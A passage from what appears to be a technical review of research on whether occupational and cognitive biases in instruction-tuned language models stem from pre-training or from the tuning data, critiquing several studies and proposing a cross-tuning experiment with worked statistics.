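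This is better evidence that the content of the fine-tuning data causes bias than the regression is, because the researchers changed the content and the bias fell. The evidence would be stronger if they had also tested deleting 75 equally common words unrelated to gender. Deleting the gendered words almost eliminated the bias in a model without pre-training, but Baksi and colleagues report only a reduction for the pre-trained model. Any bias remaining in the pre-trained model would roughly measure how much came from pre-training.

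The paper's abstract and introduction don't match its detailed results. The abstract concludes that "even slight changes to co-occurrence rates" in the fine-tuning data significantly affect bias, but balancing the pronouns, the most obvious such change, had no effect, however thoroughly the researchers did it. The introduction says that changing associations in the data helps only when the model has no pre-training, but deleting the 75 words helped a pre-trained model. The detailed results support a narrower conclusion, that removing gendered content reduces bias and balancing the pronouns doesn't.

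### When the fine-tuning data don't mention a group

Steed and colleagues' second task is less often discussed in connection with gender but may be more relevant to chatbots. The classifier had to flag toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and the bias was its tendency to flag harmless comments that mentioned groups such as gay or Jewish people. In one experiment, the researchers edited the fine-tuning data by deleting every comment that mentioned any of the groups.

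When the fine-tuning data contained nothing about a group, the pre-trained model kept nearly the same biases, with a correlation of 0.93 between its biases before and after the edit. In a model without pre-training, the correlation was 0.09. The pre-trained model apparently relied on what it had learned about the group from the web. Base-model bias also had a much larger coefficient in this task than in the biography task.

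Instruction data such as Olmo 3's resemble this case more than the biographies, since few of the examples are likely to require the model to assign a gender to a worker. On this evidence, the bias transfer hypothesis could be wrong for biographies but still largely right for chatbots.

### Debiasing the starting model

The year before Steed and colleagues' paper, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2021) reached a more hopeful conclusion about reducing bias in the starting model. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while reducing its bias, then fine-tuned the result on another task without further bias mitigation. For hate speech and dialect, the final models were usually less biased than models that skipped the first step.

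In the gender experiment, Jin and colleagues first trained the model on the biographies. At the same time, they trained a second classifier to detect each person's gender from the model's hidden states, and the model learned to make this difficult. They then trained the model on OntoNotes, a standard dataset for working out whom a pronoun refers to, and tested it on WinoBias. The table shows the gap in F1 score between sentences that fit the stereotype and those that contradict it, averaged over three runs.

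| Training before OntoNotes | WinoBias gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.04 | 0.5 |
| Biographies, without debiasing | 10.54 | 0.7 |
| Biographies, with debiasing | 9.27 | 1.4 |

Debiasing reduced the gap by 1.3 points compared with training on the same biographies without it, which is within the variation between runs. The first two rows show that ordinary training on the biographies increased the gap by 2.5 points, and that the increase remained after further training on a different task. The fine-tuning dataset seems to have added an occupational gender bias that carried over to the new task. The experiment doesn't prove that the gendered content of the biographies was responsible, though, because an extra round of training on an unrelated dataset might have had the same effect.

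When both stages used biographies, starting from a debiased model reduced the average difference in true positive rate between men and women from 13.83 points to 11.99. An extra stage of ordinary training without debiasing reduced it to 12.59, so debiasing accounts for only about a third of the improvement. Debiasing during the final stage reduced the difference to 9.61. For gender, some of the benefit of a debiased starting model may therefore carry over, but the final stage matters more. These figures conflict less with the later studies than Jin and colleagues' overall conclusion does.

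### Why a chatbot might behave differently

When RoBERTa is fine-tuned as a classifier, it gets a new output layer and must learn from the biographies which features indicate each of the 28 occupations, such as "surgeon". A chatbot keeps the output layer that its base model used to predict "he" and "she", so it also keeps the base model's pronoun preferences unless tuning changes them. The base model therefore influences a chatbot's output much more directly than a classifier's.

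The training signal is also far more concentrated in the biography task, where every example is labeled with an occupation. Instruction tuning covers thousands of tasks, and a worker's gender is usually a minor detail of the answer, if it appears at all.

*R* measures whether a model recognises a woman as a surgeon, while tests of chatbots often measure whether the chatbot makes the surgeon in a story a woman. A chatbot that made most of its surgeons women might still be worse at recognising real female surgeons from their biographies. Steed and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to tasks other than classification.

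### Gender-swapped text

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the gender of people in the training text, so that "she is a nurse" becomes "he is a nurse". If a fraction *d* of the nurses in the original text are women, the fraction in the swapped copy is 1 − *d*. Training on both copies together gives

½*d* + ½(1 − *d*) = ½

for every occupation, whatever *d* was. This also avoids the problem with "mother". After the swap, male nurses mention being fathers as often as female nurses mention being mothers, so the clue affects both genders alike. Training on the swapped copy alone reverses the associations instead of cancelling them.

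Making a good swapped copy takes some care because "his" can become "her" or "hers". *Rewriting History* (2025) uses a grammatical parser to decide between them. The paper presents a method for editing training data and retraining a model to see what changes. It applies the method to pronouns near professions and tests the retrained models on WinoBias.

A plain swap can also produce odd sentences that make the model less fluent. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, tried to fix this by having Llama 3 8B Instruct rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. They then dropped the rewrites whose meaning was most uncertain under the smaller target model. In five models, the largest being Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning on the remaining text reduced the preference for gender stereotypes without the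 usual loss of fluency.

However, the source text was news commentary rather than instructions and answers. The main comparisons were with the original models and with models trained on text that was swapped but not rewritten. Without a model trained on the unedited news, these comparisons don't show how much the swap itself contributed. The rewriting could also affect the results, because a chatbot wrote the new context and may have gender biases of its own.

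In *The Gaps between Fine Tuning and In-context Learning in Bias Evaluation*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2025) fine-tuned very small instruction-following models (61 to 256 million parameters) on gender-swapped data and compared this with prompting the models to avoid stereotypes. When both methods reduced bias by the same amount, fine-tuning harmed performance on reading comprehension and other tasks more than prompting did. It also moved the models' hidden states further from those of the original models. The loss of ability complicates any study of edited tuning data, because a model that understands questions less well may get a different bias score for that reason alone.

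### Training a model towards equal numbers

A developer can also train a model directly for a chosen balance. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025) did this with the tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. In stories beginning "Once upon a time there was a lawyer", that model had made only 18% of the lawyers women, compared with 41% of lawyers in the United States. The training penalised any departure from equal numbers of men and women in each profession, while also keeping the model close to its original behaviour. The better of two methods cut the average imbalance to less than a third of its original level, with no visible loss of story quality.

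So tuning can greatly change which gender a chatbot gives its characters, even after its developer has finished training it. The Olmo models favour women in stories, but the original 18% shows that not every tuned model does.

Fine-tuning meant to control gender in a model's output doesn't always succeed. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) asked four models for stories about a day in the life of a worker, and found gender hard to control with every method it compared, including instruction fine-tuning and DPO. The paper suggests that the model's prior links between genders and jobs may become harder to override as the text gets longer. Another possible explanation is that the training carried over poorly to the stories, which the paper used to test how well its approach generalises beyond prompts that ask for a gender directly.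 The successful Gemma experiment trained and tested on the same kind of story.

### SFT and DPO on curated examples

Mahesh (2025), in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, compared SFT with DPO, each starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and using a small dataset written for the purpose. The goal was to produce balanced descriptions of workers. Mahesh counted a sentence as balanced if it had at least one "agentic" word, such as "ambitious" or "confident", and one "communal" word, such as "caring" or "loyal". Stereotypes tend to associate agentic words with men and communal words with women. The SFT data were 750 balanced sentences made from 18 templates. The DPO data were 750 pairs, each with a balanced sentence as the chosen response and an unbalanced one as the rejected response.

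After SFT, 99.87% of the model's sentences were balanced, compared with about 4.5% after DPO. The training data covered only 15 of the study's 20 occupations, but the effect of SFT can evidently spread to occupations outside the training data. Only about 20 of 15,000 sentences were not balanced after SFT, so if the test sentences were spread evenly over all 20 occupations, more than 99% of those about the other five must have been balanced.

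Mahesh concludes that preference training cannot teach a model to include two things at once, because a preference only ranks one answer above another. The mathematics of DPO doesn't support this. DPO's implicit reward depends on the whole answer, so it can be high for balanced sentences, which contain both kinds of word, and low for all others. If balanced sentences won 99% of comparisons, the reward difference would be ln 99, or 4.6. Dividing by Mahesh's *β* of 0.1 gives an increase of 46 in the log-odds of a balanced sentence, which in the ideal case would make nearly every sentence balanced.

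The way the pairs were written is a better explanation. In one pair, the chosen text starts "ambitious and caring" and the rejected text "ambitious and driven". DPO compares the two, so the shared opening cancels out. The model learns to prefer "caring" to "driven" after "ambitious and", but it isn't trained to write "ambitious" in the first place. This fits the finding that 66% of the DPO model's sentences contained neither kind of word. SFT trains on every word of the sentence, and its learning rate was also four times as high. The experiment therefore shows that SFT worked much better with these data and settings, which is a weaker claim than the paper's.

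The study addresses occupational gender bias only through stereotyped vocabulary, because neither dataset measures or changes the worker's gender. A model could call every nurse "caring and confident" and still describe every nurse as a woman.

### From aimed tuning to ordinary tuning

These experiments show that fine-tuning can change how a model links jobs and genders, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary instruction data have this effect. Each of Mahesh's 750 examples was about a worker and demonstrated the target behaviour. If they were mixed into the 2.15 million examples for Olmo 3 Instruct, they would make up 0.035% of the data, and other examples might have the opposite effect.

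No published study appears to have balanced or gender-swapped a general instruction dataset and then measured occupational gender bias in the resulting chatbot. Such an experiment could separate the effect of the gendered content from everything else that happens in tuning. Let *c* be the change in an occupation's log-odds due to the genders in the data, and *s* the change due to everything that the original and swapped datasets share, such as the chat format and a general sharpening of predictions. If swapping the genders exactly reverses *c* and leaves *s* alone, then

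*t*(original) = *b* + *s* + *c*

*t*(swapped) = *b* + *s* − *c*

Half the difference between the two tuned models' log-odds is *c*, and their average minus the base model's log-odds is *s*. The assumption won't hold perfectly. For instance, an answer explaining that engineers needn't be men would become one explaining that they needn't be women, and the two might not have equal and opposite effects. But the experiment needs only two SFT runs on one base model, plus repeats to measure the noise.

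Olmo 3 would be an especially informative model to test. Gadhia and colleagues found that most of the workers whose gender they could label in its SFT data are men, yet the model wrote about more women after SFT. In a gender-swapped copy of the data, most of those workers would be women. If the model learns directly from such examples, training on the copy should increase the share of women it writes about even further. If the share stayed the same, the gender of the people in the data could hardly have caused the shift.

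## Experiments that swap instruction datasets between base models

Tuning one base model on a gender-swapped copy of an instruction dataset would show how the gendered examples affect that model. To compare the data's influence with the base model's, researchers have to vary both. In cross-tuning, they tune each of several base models on each of several instruction datasets. If a bias comes from a dataset, it should appear in every base model tuned on that dataset. If it comes from pre-training, it should stay with its base model whichever dataset is used. Because all the models are tuned, they can all answer the same prompts, which removes the mismatch that makes base and tuned versions hard to compare.

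The fullest cross-tuning experiment so far studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, and only one of its tests was about stereotypes.

### Cognitive biases that grew after tuning

The experiment grew out of a simpler comparison in *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), which gave base models and their tuned versions problems from psychology. In one, the model chooses between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The gamble is worth $3,200 on average, but people tend to take the certain money. A control version offers a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000, so neither option is certain. The bias score is the share of answers that are the $3,000 option in the first version, minus the same share in the control. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the strongest possible bias in the same direction as people's.

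For Mistral 7B, this score rose from 0.03 to 0.29 after tuning. The belief bias score of Google's T5 rose from −0.03 to 0.50 on valid arguments. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Most of the other scores rose too.

Some of the base models may have looked unbiased because they were bad at the task. In another test, the base version of GPT-3 almost always chose the last option. The researchers also inferred the base models' choices from probabilities but took the tuned models' choices from written answers. They left open whether the biases came from pre-training, from tuning or from both.

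### Two base models and two datasets

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran an experiment that could separate the effect of the instruction data from that of the base model. They used OLMo 7B, which Thaler and colleagues tested for occupational bias, and the 11-billion-parameter T5. They tuned each separately on the Tulu 2 mixture and on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. Three random seeds for each combination gave 12 models. The seed affects the order of the training examples and the starting values of the parameters that tuning adds.

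The released tuned versions of these two models differed sharply on some tests. On belief bias, for example, the tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and the tuned T5 scored 0.50. The two versions differed in both base model and tuning data, so either could have caused the gap. Swapping the datasets could show which did.

The tests covered 32 biases. Thirty came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 200 management scenarios for each bias. In one scenario, a manager decides what percentage of testing equipment to assign to a new procedure. The biased version first asks whether the manager intends to assign more than 74%. If that makes the model choose a higher percentage, the model has an anchoring bias. Scores run from −1 to 1, and negative scores mean a bias in the opposite direction to the human one.

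Each model's 32 scores form a list of numbers called its bias vector. A finer version has a separate score for each scenario, which makes 6,000 numbers. The researchers then asked whether the vectors group more naturally by base model or by dataset. For one model, let *a* be the average distance from its vector to the others in its group, and *b* the average distance to the vectors in the other group. The silhouette score is

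*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

averaged over all models. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and is near 0 when the grouping explains almost nothing. To test significance, the researchers shuffled the group labels 100 times and checked whether the real grouping scored higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 bias scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scenario scores |
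|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 (significant) | 0.066 (significant) |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 (significant) |
| By an algorithm that ignores the labels | 0.104 (significant) | 0.052 (significant) |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

In both columns, the base model predicts a model's biases better than the instruction dataset does. Grouping models by base model also works at least as well as using an algorithm that searches for two groups in the vectors. But the dataset also has a small effect, which is significant in the finer scores.

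All these silhouette scores are low. On the 32 bias scores, two models with the same base are 1.183 apart on average, and two with different bases are 1.327 apart, so sharing a base makes them only 11% closer. Sharing a dataset makes them 4% closer. Most of the distance between models therefore has some other cause.

### Seed variation and the size of each effect

Much of the remaining distance comes from the random seed. Across the four combinations of base model and dataset, the standard deviation between seeds averages about 0.10. That is larger than 0.088, the threshold below which Itzhak and colleagues treat a score as indistinguishable from zero. When they tuned OLMo on Tulu 2 with three different seeds, the scores for status-quo bias were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27, so a single run could have shown either a strong bias or one in the opposite direction.

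Averaging over the three seeds reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. The averages correlate with the scores of the released tuned versions at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Anyone who compares two tuned models on a single run each, as most studies of gender bias do, may mistake this noise for an effect of the data.

Clustering ranks the base model above the dataset without measuring either effect. The paper doesn't report effect sizes, but they can be calculated from its scores for each seed. For each bias, the squared differences between the 12 scores and their average can be divided among the sources of variation. Summed over all 32 biases, the base model accounts for about 20% of the variation, the dataset for 13%, combinations of the two for 11%, and the seed for 56%. Noise alone would give each of the first three sources about 7%. Subtracting that leaves roughly 13%, 6% and 4%, so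 the base model accounts for about twice as much variation as the dataset. This supports the paper's ranking, but "planted in pretraining" suggests a much larger gap.

Individual biases also depart from the average pattern. The table shows scores averaged over the three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu 2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu 2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
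| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Halo effect | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Stereotyping | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

The framing effect and belief bias follow the base model. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, follows the dataset. Its score was positive in all six models tuned on Tulu 2 and at or below 0.01 in all six tuned on Flan. The halo effect depends on the combination of base model and dataset, since it was stronger with Tulu 2 than with Flan in OLMo but weaker in T5. Among 32 biases, some such patterns will arise by chance. Still, a bias can follow the tuning data even if most others follow the base model, and occupational gender bias could do so.

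### How far the result reaches

The stereotyping scores in the table are too close to zero to count as a bias, so the swap could not show where such a bias comes from. The test also differs from the one about carpenters and nurses. Malberg and colleagues have the model estimate a characteristic of a group of people, first without naming the group and then naming it, and record whether the second answer is more stereotypical. The groups include genders and types of job, but the model never has to choose a worker's gender.

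The experiment's design probably made the dataset look less important than it is. To save computation, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA instead of tuning the whole model, and they also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They checked that their models kept at least 85% of the improvement that full tuning had brought on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but a model can do that without reproducing the fully tuned model's biases.

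OLMo and T5 also differ in more than their pre-training data. T5 has separate parts for processing the input and generating the output, whereas OLMo uses one network for both. T5 is larger, and the two models had different batch sizes and numbers of training steps. The effect of the base model includes all these differences, so even a strong result would not show that the biases came from the pre-training text.

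As a check, the researchers tested six fully tuned models released by other teams. Three were built on Llama 2 7B and three on Mistral 7B, and each had been tuned on either Tulu 2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. On the scenario scores, grouping by base model gave a silhouette of 0.096, and grouping by dataset gave 0.014. Because these models were fully tuned, LoRA can't explain the result, but the evidence is weak. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so grouping by base model would score highest by chance one time in ten. A single team had also tuned all three Mistral models and none of the Llama ones, so grouping by base model also separated the models by training recipe.

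In both comparisons the datasets overlap, which is perhaps a bigger problem. The Tulu 2 mixture includes a sample of Flan and many ShareGPT conversations, so each comparison was between a dataset and a mixture that contained part of it. Two datasets with nothing in common might have produced a larger difference between the models.

Calling the bias "planted" also relies on an assumption in the paper's causal diagram, that pre-training gives the model a latent bias and tuning affects how much of it appears in the answers. The experiment measured only answers, so it can't show that the latent bias existed before tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined models' hidden states for a related set of biases, in which a cue in the prompt makes a model change its answer. Four of the five base models changed their answers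 at most 4% as often as their tuned versions did. The base models' hidden states contained a faint trace of the bias, and the signal was three to five times as strong after tuning. If other biases behave like this, a bias may begin weakly in pre-training and gain most of its strength in tuning.

### Opinions that follow the data

The dataset had a much larger effect in similar experiments on opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on WildChat and on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. They asked the models 550 questions about subjects such as abortion and immigration, and had GPT-4o label each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

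On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers by 38 percentage points. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15. This matches the training data. Among the examples most similar to the test questions, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The other base models showed the same contrast between the two datasets. Neither dataset's creators set out to teach opinions. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote many of its answers.

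Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the data more closely. They tuned three base models on survey questions, mixing answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in 11 proportions from 0% to 100%. All three models' answers followed the mixture but usually exaggerated it, so a modest majority in the data became a larger one in the model's answers. On questions that the training data didn't cover, the models shifted in the same direction, but less. The effect should be far weaker with ordinary instruction data, because every training example in this study was an opinion question.

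Liu and colleagues also trained three smaller models, two of them from other families, on answers that some of the tuned models gave to ordinary tasks. The smaller models picked up the tuned models' preferences even though the training data contained no explicit opinion questions. Preferences about the gender of workers might pass from GPT-4.1 to Olmo 3 in the same way, even if the data contains few stories about workers.

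These results are compatible with those for cognitive biases if a dataset matters most for behaviours that its examples involve. WildChat contains plenty of opinionated conversation, but few instructions involve loss aversion or the framing effect, so Itzhak and colleagues tested behaviour that instruction data had little chance to change. Occupational gender bias probably falls between these two cases, because instruction data mention many workers but the answers are rarely about their gender.

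### A two-way design for jobs and genders

No published study appears to have swapped instruction datasets between base models and then measured occupational gender bias. Gadhia and colleagues followed one base model through one sequence of datasets. Yahia and colleagues compared three model families before and after tuning, and the preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5 but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. Each family had its own tuning data, so the difference could come from the data, the base models or how the two combined.

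Cross-tuning would separate these explanations. For one occupation, let *y* be the log-odds that a worker is female in the stories of one tuned model. Then

*y* = *m* + *B* + *D* + *I* + *ε*

where *m* is the average over all the models, *B* depends on the base model, *D* on the dataset and *I* on the particular combination. The last term, *ε*, is noise from the seed and from the limited number of stories. *B*, *D* and *I* each average zero. The researcher fits the equation separately for every occupation, then compares the dataset effects across occupations to see whether they amount to a uniform shift, a change of gradient or something specific to certain jobs.

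This invented example uses two base models, P and Q, and two datasets, X and Y. The table shows the log-odds of a female worker, with the female share in brackets.

| Base model and dataset | Carpenter | Engineer | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, tuned on X | −3 (4.7%) | 1 (73.1%) | 3 (95.3%) |
| P, tuned on Y | −4 (1.8%) | 0 (50.0%) | 2 (88.1%) |
| Q, tuned on X | −1 (26.9%) | −1 (26.9%) | 3 (95.3%) |
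| Q, tuned on Y | −2 (11.9%) | −2 (11.9%) | 2 (88.1%) |

For engineers, *m* is −0.5. *B* is 1 for P and −1 for Q, *D* is 0.5 for X and −0.5 for Y, and *I* is zero. Choosing X instead of Y raises the log-odds of a woman by 1 in every job, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Choosing P instead of Q raises the log-odds for engineers and lowers them for carpenters by the same amount, so its average effect over the three jobs is zero, and the whole difference in the average log-odds comes from the dataset.

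A clustering test on the same numbers gives a silhouette score of 0.44 for grouping by base model and −0.11 for grouping by dataset. These scores would suggest that the bias came from pre-training, because the base models differ more in total, but would not show that one dataset pushed every occupation towards women. This is the main reason to estimate the effects for each occupation rather than repeat the clustering.

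Suppose Q tuned on Y had log-odds of −1 for engineers instead of −2. Dataset X would then raise the log-odds by 1 on P and leave them unchanged on Q. The average effect would be 0.5, which matches neither model, and *I* would no longer be zero. A developer who tested the dataset only on Q would wrongly conclude that it had no effect on engineers for any base model.

The number of runs needed depends on the noise, which nobody has measured for this task in current models. Suppose the log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.3 between seeds, and each model writes 160 stories about an occupation in which about half the workers are women. With three seeds for each of the four combinations, the difference between the datasets would have a standard error of about 0.20. An effect as large as the one Gadhia and colleagues estimated for the SFT step, 0.84 in log-odds, would be clearly detectable. The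 difference in the dataset's effect between P and Q would have a standard error twice as large, so a moderate interaction could easily go undetected.

Studies of older models give some idea of how much occupational gender bias varies with the random seed used in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes five BERT models that were pre-trained on the same text with different seeds, then each fine-tuned 20 times on pronoun resolution. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the BLS figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The paper's statistics imply that the pre-training seed accounted for about a quarter of this variation and the fine-tuning seed for the rest. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, Tang and Jiang (2022) compared BERT's pronoun preferences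 for 923 professions and found a correlation of only about 0.60 between pre-training runs with different seeds.

Part of *B* would therefore reflect luck in pre-training rather than the corpus. Repeating the pre-training of a large model is too expensive for most researchers, but they could use four or five base models instead of two. At least one dataset should contain only human-written answers, because the design measures X relative to Y. If GPT-4.1 had written the answers in both, any shift towards women that they shared would be included in *m*.

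A first version would require no training, because Itzhak and colleagues have released their models. A researcher could measure the probabilities that all 12 assign to "he" and "she" after a list of job titles. Probabilities would be safer than generated stories, because many of Flan's answers are short and a model tuned on them may not write a story long enough to reveal anyone's gender. If both OLMo and T5 gave "she" a higher probability relative to "he" after tuning on Tulu 2 than after tuning on Flan, that would be the first direct evidence that the choice of instruction data can shift occupational gender bias across base models.
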